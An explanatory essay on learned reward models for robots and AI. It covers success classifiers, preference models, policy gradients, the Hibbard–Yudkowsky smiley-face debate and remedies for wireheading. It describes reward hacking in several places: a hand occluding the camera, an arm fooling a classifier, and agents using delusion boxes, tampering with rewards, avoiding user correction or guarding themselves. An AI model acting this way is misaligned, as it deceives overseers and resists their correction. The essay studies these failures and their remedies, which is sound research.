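# From recognising a target state to intended behaviour in learned reward models

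## How does a learned reward model turn recognition into behaviour?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a language model, by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting it to make high-scoring actions more likely. Sometimes a programmer can write the scoring rule by hand. Often nobody knows how to write the rule, although almost anyone would recognise the desired result, such as a tidy room or a helpful answer. Engineers then collect human judgements and fit a *reward model* to them, a learned function that assigns a score to a state, an action or a whole output. The agent trains on those scores.

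The *target state* is the condition of the world that the designers want the agent to bring about. Even if a reward model recognises the target state very well, the agent can still behave in ways nobody intended, because the model only outputs a number. A training algorithm has to use many such numbers to change the agent, which then acts, perhaps in a new environment.

### A cup, a shelf and a camera

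Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf, and the only evidence of success is what the cameras record.

The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as where the cup is, how firmly the gripper holds it, and whether the shelf is level. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the sensors, here an image and some readings from the arm. An *action* is one small movement. The *policy*, $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$, and its parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training changes. The *reward* $R_t$ is the score the agent receives at step $t$, and an *episode* is one complete attempt at the task.

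Textbooks often blur state and observation. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, treats the agent's input as the full state for simplicity, but adds that the same algorithms run on observations, possibly with worse performance because information is missing. The difference is hard to ignore with a real robot. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, trained an arm to push memory modules and other parts into place. Their policy receives two wrist-camera images, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and the gripper's position, orientation and velocity, but not the full state or the reward.

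Training aims at more than the next reward. It maximises the expected *return*, the sum of rewards over the rest of the episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^{i} \, R_{t+1+i}$$

Here $T$ is the last step and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by $\gamma$, the third by $\gamma^2$, and so on up to step $T$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot receives a reward of 1 when the cup arrives on the shelf, which ends the episode. Counted from the start, arriving at the fifth step is worth $0.9^4$, about 0.66, and arriving at the tenth is worth about 0.39, so the robot does better by being quick. If the episode instead runs for ever and the robot receives 1 for every step the cup stays on the shelf, arriving at the fifth step is worth about 6.6. A camera and a classifier would recognise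 the cup equally well under both schemes, but the second gives ten times as much for the same arrival and also rewards leaving the cup alone afterwards.

The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following that policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

If the robot's current policy shelves the cup at the fifth step in half of its attempts and never in the rest, the starting state has a value of about 0.33 under the scheme that gives reward on arrival. Value is the average of the returns collected in individual attempts under the current policy, so it changes whenever the policy changes.

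### Two kinds of reward model

*SERL* (2024), which describes a software suite for training robots, gives a reason for learning the reward: a robot that works from images needs some perception system just to determine whether it has finished. The usual tool is a *success classifier*, a reward model that estimates the probability that the scene has reached the target state. *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations* (2021) defines it as a function from one or more camera images to a number between 0 and 1. Each training image is labelled 1 for finished or 0 for unfinished, and training reduces the difference between the output and the label.

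*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an operator who collected images by driving the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a hand-held 3D controller, and clicking its button when the robot succeeded. Images of success got the label 1 and all the others got 0. For some tasks the operator also recorded extra examples of likely mistakes, scenes that look finished but are not, or look unfinished but are. In *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning* (2021), the classifier learned from 6,400 images of a robot and some cubes. Each of ten sessions supplied 200 images with a cube in the robot's hand and 440 with the cube outside it, because the robot would meet failure more often than success. For the cup, the equivalent is one set of images with the cup on the shelf and another with the cup on the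 table, on the floor or in mid-air. The classifier picks up on whatever separates the two sets, which may or may not be the cup's presence on the shelf.

Engineers then convert the probability into a reward in different ways. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) proposed using the logarithm of the probability. Johannsmeier and Narang use a cut-off, with a reward of 1 if the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the classifier gives probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 to two images of a cup that is nowhere near the shelf. The cut-off turns both into 0, while the logarithm turns them into about −4.6 and −6.9, so the robot gains by moving from the second scene to the first. Yet no human ranked those scenes, since every unfinished image had the same label. The cut-off avoids this accidental guidance but gives no guidance at all until the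 cup is on the shelf. Johannsmeier and Narang compensate with 20 human demonstrations per task and an operator who takes over when the arm goes astray.

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most robotic learning still relies on a signal of final success, and surveys a growing number of models that score partial progress instead. Some need no task-specific training. *TOPReward* (2026), for example, takes an existing vision-language model, which handles both images and text, and computes a completion score from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

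The other common kind is the *preference model*. People often find it easier to compare two things than to grade one. Show a judge two clips, one in which the robot sets the cup down gently and one in which it drops the cup onto the shelf from a height. A success classifier should give both final scenes the same score. The judge will probably pick the gentle clip, and a preference model can learn from the choice. It assigns each clip a single score $r$ and treats the difference between scores as the strength of the preference:

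$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. With scores of 2 for the gentle clip and 1 for the drop, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the gentle one is $\sigma(1)$, or 73 per cent. Training minimises $-\ln \sigma(r(A) - r(B))$ over pairs in which judges preferred $A$. This pushes the preferred score up and the other down, most strongly where the model's prediction was most wrong. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models for language models, describes the same method for text, in which a language model with an added output that yields one number is trained on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The trained model can score a single answer, although it learned only from pairs.

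Two properties of the formula matter for behaviour. It uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 12 and 11 fit the judges' choices exactly as well as 2 and 1. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and no particular score inherently means "finished". The formula also requires a single consistent scale. If most judges prefer $A$ to $B$, most prefer $B$ to $C$, and most prefer $C$ to $A$, no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. Zhang and colleagues flag this as a weakness in converting comparisons to rewards.

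### One update of the policy

None of this has moved the arm yet. The simplest algorithm that does so is REINFORCE, a *policy-gradient* method, meaning that it adjusts the policy's parameters directly in the direction that should raise the return. The robot runs its current policy for a whole episode. The computer records each observation, each action and each reward, works out the return $G_t$ that followed each action, and then changes the parameters once for every step:

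$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid O_t)$$

The last factor is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make the action the robot just took more probable on that observation. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small constant. The return sets how far the parameters move in that direction, and a negative return reverses it. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as raising the probability of actions in proportion to the reward they receive.

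In a toy policy, a robot that sees the cup either lifts it, with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, or pushes it along the table. At $\theta = 0$ the two actions are equally likely. Suppose the robot lifts the cup, shelves it at the fifth step and receives a return of 0.66. The gradient of $\ln \sigma(\theta)$ is 0.5, so with $\alpha = 1$ (far too large for real use) $\theta$ moves to 0.33 and the probability of lifting rises from 50 to 58 per cent. If the return had been −0.66, the probability would have fallen to 42 per cent. If the robot had dropped the cup and received a return of 0, $\theta$ would not have changed.

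That last case is a problem, because failed attempts should also change behaviour. Practitioners therefore usually subtract a baseline, such as a typical return, from each attempt's return, so that the actions in a worse-than-usual attempt become less likely. Wu describes GRPO, an algorithm for language models that uses the average reward of several attempts as the baseline. The method is also noisy. If the robot twitched before it lifted the cup, the update makes the twitch more likely too. Because twitching makes no difference to the outcome, this effect averages out, but only over many more episodes.

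In the formula, the reward only scales the step, whose direction depends on the observation, the action and the parameters. So the agent need not perceive the reward as an input. *PAKT* uses a more elaborate algorithm than REINFORCE, and its reward affects the policy indirectly. A second network, the critic, learns to predict returns, and the policy shifts towards actions for which the critic predicts high returns. The policy's own inputs are still images and gripper readings. An engineer could delete the success classifier after training, and the policy would still choose actions with the same probabilities given the same observations.

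*Models don't get reward* argues that reward is a mechanism for selecting parameters, and compares training to breeding from those dogs, out of a hundred, that sit on command. The comparison rightly leaves out any treat for the dogs, but it is slightly off about breeding, because gradient training adjusts one set of parameters many times instead of choosing among many sets. A designer may also feed the latest reward back in as an extra input, which lets the agent perceive it, but the training algorithm doesn't need this.

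### Four links between the state and the behaviour

For recognition of the target state to end in the intended behaviour, four things have to hold:

1. The observation reflects the state.
2. The score matches the state.
3. Maximising the summed scores requires the intended behaviour.
4. The trained agent's motives carry over to new situations.

The observation doesn't fully reflect the state when the gripper holds the cup slightly in front of the shelf, exactly in line with the camera, because the image could be identical to one of a cup standing on the shelf. A reward model whose only input is that image must give both scenes the same score, however much labelled data it trained on. Zhang and colleagues list occlusion, poor viewpoints and missing history among the causes of such ambiguity. History matters when a robot has to move several objects, since its first and second picks can look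 nearly the same. A second camera or a longer run of frames helps the model distinguish such states.

The score can also be wrong when the image shows everything needed to judge the scene. Suppose that in every picture labelled 1 the operator had already drawn the gripper back to the right. The classifier may then give a high score to a withdrawn gripper with the cup still on the table. The *intended reward*, the score under an error-free measure of what the designers want, is 0 there. Even rare errors of this kind can matter because training can steer the robot towards them. *SERL* warns that an agent that optimises a classifier's output may discover states that fool it. Large general-purpose models have not removed the problem. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on recordings of real robots, found large and uneven gaps across robots and scenes, and concluded that even small mistakes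 in the reward can affect how much a policy improves.

A reward model can rank every state correctly and still give the highest total score to the wrong behaviour. Suppose a preference model scores every image of the shelved cup at 1.5 and every other image at 0.5, a ranking that matches what the judges wanted. An episode ends when the cup reaches the shelf, or after 20 steps. Without discounting, a robot that shelves the cup at the fifth step collects four times 0.5 and then 1.5, for a total of 3.5. A robot that waves the cup around for all 20 steps collects 10. If both scores are lowered by half a point, the totals become 1 and 0, and shelving wins. The judges' comparisons fit both versions equally well, because the preference model's formula uses only the differences between scores. (A language model that gets one score for a whole answer avoids this problem, though not similar ones.)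 Human judgement can cause a similar problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they regard as a means to it. A judge who gives credit for a gripper near the cup, since reaching comes before lifting, may have taught the model to reward hovering there.

The last link concerns *motivation*, a disposition to choose actions because the agent expects them to lead to a particular thing. Suppose the shelf in training was always red. A robot disposed to put cups on shelves and a robot disposed to put cups on red surfaces would have behaved alike and received the same returns in every episode, so no update could have favoured one disposition over the other. In a kitchen with a white shelf and a red tray, the second robot competently carries the cup to the tray. High success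 under training conditions is therefore weak evidence of which disposition a robot has. The policies in *PAKT* succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of test runs on four insertion tasks, but these runs used the same kind of arm and started with the part already in the gripper. Johannsmeier and Narang list other robots and other kinds of task as untested. A disposition to pursue the score itself could also fit the training record, though *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that we should expect policy-gradient training to produce one.

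## Would a machine rewarded for recognising happiness make people happy?

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed human happiness as the target state for machines far more intelligent than people. It is much harder to judge whether a person is happy than whether a cup is on a shelf. The dispute over Hibbard's proposal lasted more than a decade, and he eventually abandoned the idea, though not because of the objection the dispute is remembered for.

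### The proposal and the tiny smiling faces

Hibbard proposed in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforces whatever the machine has been doing and unhappiness discourages it. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness and use those predictions as values. Hibbard's main critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, quoted the central passage at length in an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006).

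The recogniser is a hard-wired success classifier, so nobody retrains it. In 2004 Hibbard revised the proposal so that the machine would keep relearning who is human and who is happy, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions.

Yudkowsky's objection in *Magical Categories* starts with cases the recogniser has never seen. He imagines training data with smiles on one side and frowns, cats, boats and cars on the other. Later, a far more capable machine meets or builds molecule-sized smiley faces. One classification rule groups them with the smiles and another with the boats, and both rules fit every label in the training data.

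Part of the difficulty is that training labels leave most cases undecided. There are $2^4 = 16$ ways to sort four images into "smile" and "not a smile". Labelling three of the images leaves two ways, which differ on the fourth. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images, and any training set covers only a tiny fraction of them. How the rest are classified depends on the learning method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to extend the labels in one way rather than another. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that he could never trace to a source. In the story, a network learned to separate photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest, and passed a test on 100 photographs held back from training. It had actually learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photographs had been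 taken on cloudy days.

The counting shows that the labels permit a bad category, not that a network would learn one. If learning methods picked at random among the permitted categories, no classifier would work on new photographs. But Yudkowsky's second premise is that the machine searches for whatever scores highly, so even a rare error in the recogniser can matter a great deal. The problem is worse because nobody labels molecular smiley faces as mistakes before the machine can build them. Once it can, Yudkowsky argues, a vast number of tiny faces will outweigh the programmers' frowns.

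Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called it contradictory to suppose that a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet too stupid to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human one. He pointed out that even the neural networks of the time could learn that distinction, and argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser more accurate than any human. Yudkowsky answered that "the AI *is* the code", not something that is handed the code to look over and correct.

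An agent's model of the world is separate from the recogniser that supplies its reward, so the agent can know that it has made a molecular smiley face and still receive reward for it. Suppose the recogniser scores a laughing child at 0.95 and a molecular smiley at 0.6, and the agent can spend the same resources on one child or on a billion smileys. If its reward is the sum of the scores, it receives 600 million for the smileys and 0.95 for the child. The agent needs no false belief to prefer the smileys, so Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails.

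His claim that the recogniser itself would be excellent is a stronger reply. It answers the objection in the case of smiley faces, and it has held up, since a current vision-language model can easily tell a smiley from a face. But it changes the proposal, in which "relatively simple machines" did the recognising, and it requires the recogniser to keep up with everything the agent learns to build. The models in *RoboReward* already struggled to judge ordinary robots, whose behaviour is surely easier to judge than anything a superintelligence might stage.

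The smiley faces are probably the weakest part of Yudkowsky's case, but he has a fallback argument that doesn't need them. In his example, the recogniser picks out exactly the expressions that Hibbard would call smiles, and a machine with enough power still tears off people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and starts making copies.

### Would a clever machine notice the mistake?

Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, took Hibbard's side. One of his arguments concerns *checking code*, a part of the machine that compares its plans with what the programmers now say they intended. If the machine proposes to tile the galaxy with smileys, the programmers say no and the plan stops. Yudkowsky had agreed that some such check would be a very good idea, but warned that a machine that prefers to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best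 by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine wouldn't check with the programmers first.

Loosemore's objection is fair. Yudkowsky's example makes the programmers' approval one more quantity to maximise, whereas Loosemore means a veto that comes before any action. Designers would still have to define what counts as asking and as free consent, and a machine that gains from a "yes" has a reason to word the question to get one. But adding a check doesn't automatically lead to the brain surgery.

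Loosemore's main argument is less convincing. He argues that a superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and that the programmers' horror would be overwhelming evidence that it had gone wrong here. To carry on, the machine would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thinks that a machine that contradicted itself in this way could never have become superintelligent. He would prefer to spread a machine's motives over many weak constraints, so that one bad definition couldn't determine everything it does, although he acknowledges that nobody has built a general AI of that kind.

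One of Loosemore's readers replied with the example of a machine programmed to maximise B001, a predicate that was its designers' best attempt to define benevolence. The machine may well realise that B001 isn't what people mean by benevolence, but it will maximise B001 anyway, because nothing in its program refers to what people mean. Its belief that "this smiley will score 0.6" is true, so a machine that doubts its own reasoning can recheck that belief without finding an error. The designers made the mistake earlier, when they chose what to reward. Loosemore's argument does apply to a machine whose objective is whatever its designers intended, and which treats their instructions as evidence of what they intended.

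### The 2012 concession

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard concedes that the machine he proposed would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. By 2008 he had replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction" as the thing to recognise, but that version has the same error. He still rejects the claim about tiny smiling faces, and adds that his admission makes it moot. That conclusion seems hasty, because the two failures need different repairs.

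Suppose a machine is rewarded when it recognises a lonely widower as satisfied with his life. It could get that reward by showing its own camera a photograph of him laughing, by altering his brain so that he is deeply content to stare at a wall, or by helping him make peace with his daughter.

The photograph only imitates the target state. The widower is as lonely as before, and a better recogniser would give the scene a low score. The man with the altered brain, however, really is satisfied. A perfect recogniser of satisfaction would score him as highly as the man who made peace with his daughter, and perhaps higher, because this kind of brain surgery produces satisfaction more reliably than reconciliation does. The designers wanted him to be satisfied by means he would accept, but they rewarded only the satisfaction.

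Whether a result is a counterfeit depends on the target state. A machine that wires a face into a smile has produced a real smile, though by monstrous means, so the result is a counterfeit if the target is happiness but not if the target is smiles.

Better recognition therefore helps with the photograph but doesn't protect the altered widower. To protect him, the designers would have to score how his satisfaction came about, or judge the result by the wishes he had beforehand. Neither is simple, because friends, teachers and therapists change what satisfies people all the time, and a total ban on changing people might rule out the reconciliation too.

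### Acting on the signal, and on the lesson

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau describe the *delusion box*, a general form of holding a photograph up to one's own camera. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, and the box applies the program to the observation that comes back. At first the program leaves observations unchanged.

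A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

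$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest work gives an average reward of 0.5, the agent must be about 67 per cent sure before it switches. If the average is 0.9, it must be about 91 per cent sure. A higher reward from honest work only delays the switch, because Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make the agent as sure as necessary.

Ring and Orseau consider three other agents. One pursues a goal defined by its observations, and programs the box to display the goal as reached. Another gets utility from predicting its observations correctly, and has the box produce something predictable. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, leaves the box alone most of the time, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about. Ring and Orseau also let the world overwrite the agent's code. Under certain conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only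 task is to survive, since any change to its code could end the stream of maximum rewards. A happiness machine of this kind would guard itself and its box, and people would matter to it only if they could threaten or help it. No computer could run these idealised agents, and few of Ring and Orseau's arguments about them are full proofs.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed to stop treating reward as the objective. The LessWrong entry *value learning* summarises the idea: the agent considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its probability. If $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, its value is

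$$V(h) = \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

The designers specify what counts as evidence about the right $U$, through $P(U \mid h)$, rather than writing down $U$ itself. *Value learners and wireheading*, a post on the same site, points out that this blocks wireheading in the traditional sense, in which an agent stimulates its own reward channel. The updating rule is an abstract part of how the agent evaluates histories, so the agent has no physical mechanism to manipulate.

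A gap remains because the agent's own actions are part of $h$, so it may be able to choose which evidence it gets. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) had already set out conditions under which this is a problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, later analysed the problem for agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it.

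Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a reward function. Becoming a banker is easier, so it gives a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother. The child then learns nothing, because it has chosen the reward function by choosing whom to ask. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can shift the reward function that the agent should expect to end up with.

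Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother also loses the child 1 point, whichever career the child ends up with. Judged as a banker, the child gets 9 points by asking the mother and 10 by asking the father. Judged as a doctor, it gets 0 by asking the mother and 1 by asking the father. Asking the father is better on both scales. The child still asks the mother, because it is then judged as a banker and gets 9 points, while asking the father would mean being judged as a doctor and getting 1.

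An agent can still manipulate the learning process when the odds are fixed. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent will receive reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can invert the rule so that it receives reward if the other side wins. Whether or not it does so, the reward function has a 50 per cent chance of favouring white, so the process is unriggable. But the agent inverts the rule, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

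Armstrong and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment fix the reward function and the agent can only discover them. In the career example, this holds if the parents are sure to choose the same career and the child just doesn't know which. People's wishes are seldom that settled. A machine that learns what satisfies the widower by asking him could make its job easier by asking when he is tired and will settle for anything.

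### Two remedies for the signal problem

In the same year as his concession, Hibbard (2012) proposed a remedy for the delusion box in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its history of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the state of that model rather than directly from its observations.

His worked example is a world of three true-or-false variables, two of which the agent can see. The agent receives utility 1 when it guesses the hidden variable correctly and 0 otherwise. The variables follow a repeating pattern, with a 1 per cent chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent also has a delusion box, a switch it can use to replace what it sees with values it chooses.

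While the agent watches the world, it can work out the hidden variable from what it saw a moment ago. If it turns on the box, it stops seeing the disturbances. Hibbard's equations imply that after 70 steps its guesses would be right only about 72 per cent of the time, and that their accuracy would drift towards 50 per cent. The fake observations don't help, because the agent's model includes the fact that it faked them. The agent expects more utility with the box off, so it leaves it off.

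Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares this to his own reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He uses his model of the world to predict that addiction would damage his health and marriage, both of which he cares about now.

Hibbard himself points out some limits. He gives examples but no general proof. If the environment were perfectly predictable, an agent that had learned the model would need no further observations, so it would place no extra value on seeing clearly. The designers also have to specify the utility before the model exists. "John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent's eventual model contains something that matches John Smith and something that matches his health. An inaccurate model can also cause simpler failures, such as Hibbard's example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

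*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that some utility functions directly endorse self-delusion. An accurate model of the world contains the reward signal too, and an agent whose utility is the value of that signal gains by clamping it to the maximum. So the utility has to refer to the right part of the model. (Hibbard replied that his functions were different in spirit from the ones examined there.)

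The other remedy deals with an agent that could change its reward function. It is an older idea that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed under the name *current-RF optimisation*, where RF stands for reward function. Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the settings of the reward function at time $t$, and $S_t$ for the state. At time $k$, an ordinary agent plans to maximise the first of these sums, and a current-RF agent the second:

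$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

The current-RF agent simulates the futures that different plans would lead to, scores them all with its current reward function, and acts on the best plan. Suppose a happiness machine could install a new reward function that gives a reward of 1,000 for an empty room. The ordinary agent predicts the reward of 1,000 and installs the new function. The current-RF agent gains nothing by installing it, because it scores the same future with its current function, which gives no reward for a room with no happy people in it.

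Much depends on how the agent treats future changes to its own reward function. Everitt and colleagues use a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A current-RF agent judges outcomes by its present reward function. If it foresees how a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, because the correction would lead it to gather fewer of them. An agent that plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions does best. It has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, and in this grid it ends up gathering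 diamonds. But it also won't protect a good reward function from accidental changes.

The guarantees assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also treat false inputs as a separate problem, because even an unaltered reward function can receive them. Drawing on Hibbard's idea, they address this by computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going.

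They also discuss ways to make reward learning uninfluenceable. One is to use the reward function the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The agent then can't gain by asking the widower when he is tired. But it may ignore a correction he would not have made under the harmless policy. It may also still have an incentive to learn faster, and forceful interrogation is one way to do that.

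None of this solves the problem of the altered widower if the reward is simply his satisfaction. An accurate world model represents him as satisfied, because he is, and today's reward function gives that future the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their principles leave open how to specify a good reward function, and Hibbard's error was in that specification. The analysis by Everitt and colleagues also concerns agents that plan to maximise the stated sum. Alex Turner has raised the separate question of whether training with a reward for smiles would produce an agent that wants smiles.

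### A reward trained on smiles

Researchers have built a modest system related to the 2001 proposal. In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) asked five people to explore a simulated maze by car for about 11 minutes each while a webcam recorded their faces. An existing program scored how much each driver was smiling. The researchers then trained a network on about 64,000 frames to predict the driver's smile from the view of the maze, without any images of faces.

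They combined it with a policy trained to imitate a human driver. At each step, the car chose among five steering angles by adding the imitation policy's score for an angle to six times the predicted smile. For comparison, they tried random steering, the imitation policy alone, and the imitation policy with an earlier reward by McDuff and Kapoor that mimics the body's stress responses.

| Steering | Seconds before a collision | Area covered per run (m²) | Collisions |
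|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 108 | 230 |
| Imitation alone | 52.9 | 727 | 38 |
| Imitation and stress reward | 87.6 | 953 | 23 |
| Imitation and smile reward | 79.8 | 1,059 | 27 |

With the smile reward, the car covered 46 per cent more ground per run than with imitation alone. This was because its runs lasted longer; its coverage per second was slightly lower (13.3 square metres against 13.8). With the stress reward, the car was better at avoiding collisions but covered less ground. Zadok and colleagues then used images from the drives to train vision systems, and reported faster learning on tasks such as estimating depth.

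The predicted smiles helped the car explore a maze, which was all the researchers wanted from them. The experiment can't settle the argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, because the car had no way to affect the people whose smiles had trained it and could only steer towards views like the ones they had smiled at.

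## What happens when an agent is trained to satisfy a success classifier?

Engineers usually test a success classifier on images collected before the agent's training begins. Once training starts, the agent's actions determine which images the classifier receives. When the classifier wrongly accepts a failure, the agent earns a reward, and the next update makes the actions that led to that failure more likely. A low error rate on the test set is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate during training, because the images keep changing as the agent learns.

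### The same error rate, two different robots

Suppose a robot new to the task shelves the cup in 1 attempt out of 1,000, and the classifier accepts 99 per cent of successes and 1 per cent of failures. The classifier is right 99 per cent of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each. But in 100,000 attempts, the robot succeeds 100 times and fails 99,900 times. The classifier accepts 99 of the successes and 999 of the failures, so only 99 of the 1,098 rewarded attempts, about 9 per cent, are successes.

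If $p$ is the robot's success rate, $t$ the share of successes that the classifier accepts and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts, then

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{reward}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

The result depends heavily on $p$. If human demonstrations first raise the robot's success rate to 1 in 10, about 92 per cent of the attempts the same classifier rewards are real successes. This is one reason to start from demonstrations, as Johannsmeier and Narang did.

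A figure of 9 per cent sounds fatal, but it needn't be. What matters is which failures the classifier accepts. Many training methods charge the policy a penalty for moving away from its starting point, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence. The best policy under such a penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the starting policy's probability of making an attempt of kind $x$, $r(x)$ is the average reward for that kind of attempt, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Let $\beta$ be 0.1.

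In one version of the story, every failure has the same 1 per cent chance of being accepted by mistake, perhaps because of flicker in the camera. Successes then earn 0.99 on average and failures 0.01. The errors average out, so the best policy succeeds in about 95 per cent of attempts.

In the other version, the classifier rejects nearly all failures but always accepts the 1 per cent in which the gripper hovers in front of the shelf. The best policy hovers in about 91 per cent of attempts and succeeds in 9 per cent. The two classifiers have identical error rates, so a test that reports only error rates could not distinguish them. A team that tracked only the success rate would also be pleased with the second robot, because that rate has risen ninetyfold.

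A second check needs a different source of evidence, such as another viewpoint or a sensor under the shelf, because the hovering gripper will look just as convincing in the next frame from the same camera. If the two checks' errors were independent, 91 per cent of attempts that passed both would be successes, even at the original success rate of 1 in 1,000.

### The best score may lie far from the training images

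Hovering was something the robot already did, but training can also lead it to scenes unlike any in the classifier's data. As with Yudkowsky's smiley faces, the training labels don't determine how the classifier will score such scenes, and a bizarre scene may score higher than any real success. Similarly, when researchers adjust an image to maximise an ordinary image classifier's score for "dog", the result isn't a picture of a dog.

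A test set will rarely reveal such a scene. If one scene in a million fools the classifier, 10,000 random test images have only a 1 per cent chance of including one. An agent that makes ten million attempts would meet about ten by luck, and training makes it return to those. A robot has to arrange physical objects rather than set individual pixels, which narrows the search, but it can arrange more scenes as its abilities grow.

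In an early example, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot hand on human judgements, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) shows a case without any human judge during training. A robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker. It learned to hold a peculiar position, unlike any in the negative examples, to which the classifier assigned a success probability of 1.0 even though the robot had not solved the task.

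Singh concludes that a fixed set of negative examples would have to cover everywhere the robot could go, and nobody can photograph all of that in advance.

### Letting the robot collect the negative examples

VICE, short for variational inverse control with events, gets its negative examples from the robot, so the user supplies only images of success. The policy first trains against the current classifier. The classifier then trains to separate the user's images from images the policy has produced, all of which count as negatives. These two steps alternate until the classifier can no longer tell the two sets of images apart.

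To see why this removes the peculiar arm position, let $p^*(s)$ be how often an image $s$ occurs among the user's examples and $p_\pi(s)$ how often it occurs among the policy's images. With equal weight on both sets, the ideal classifier outputs

$$D(s) = \frac{p^*(s)}{p^*(s) + p_\pi(s)}$$

The arm position never occurs among the user's examples, so its ideal score drops to 0 once the policy has visited it. The policy can exploit the position only until training lowers the classifier's actual score for it.

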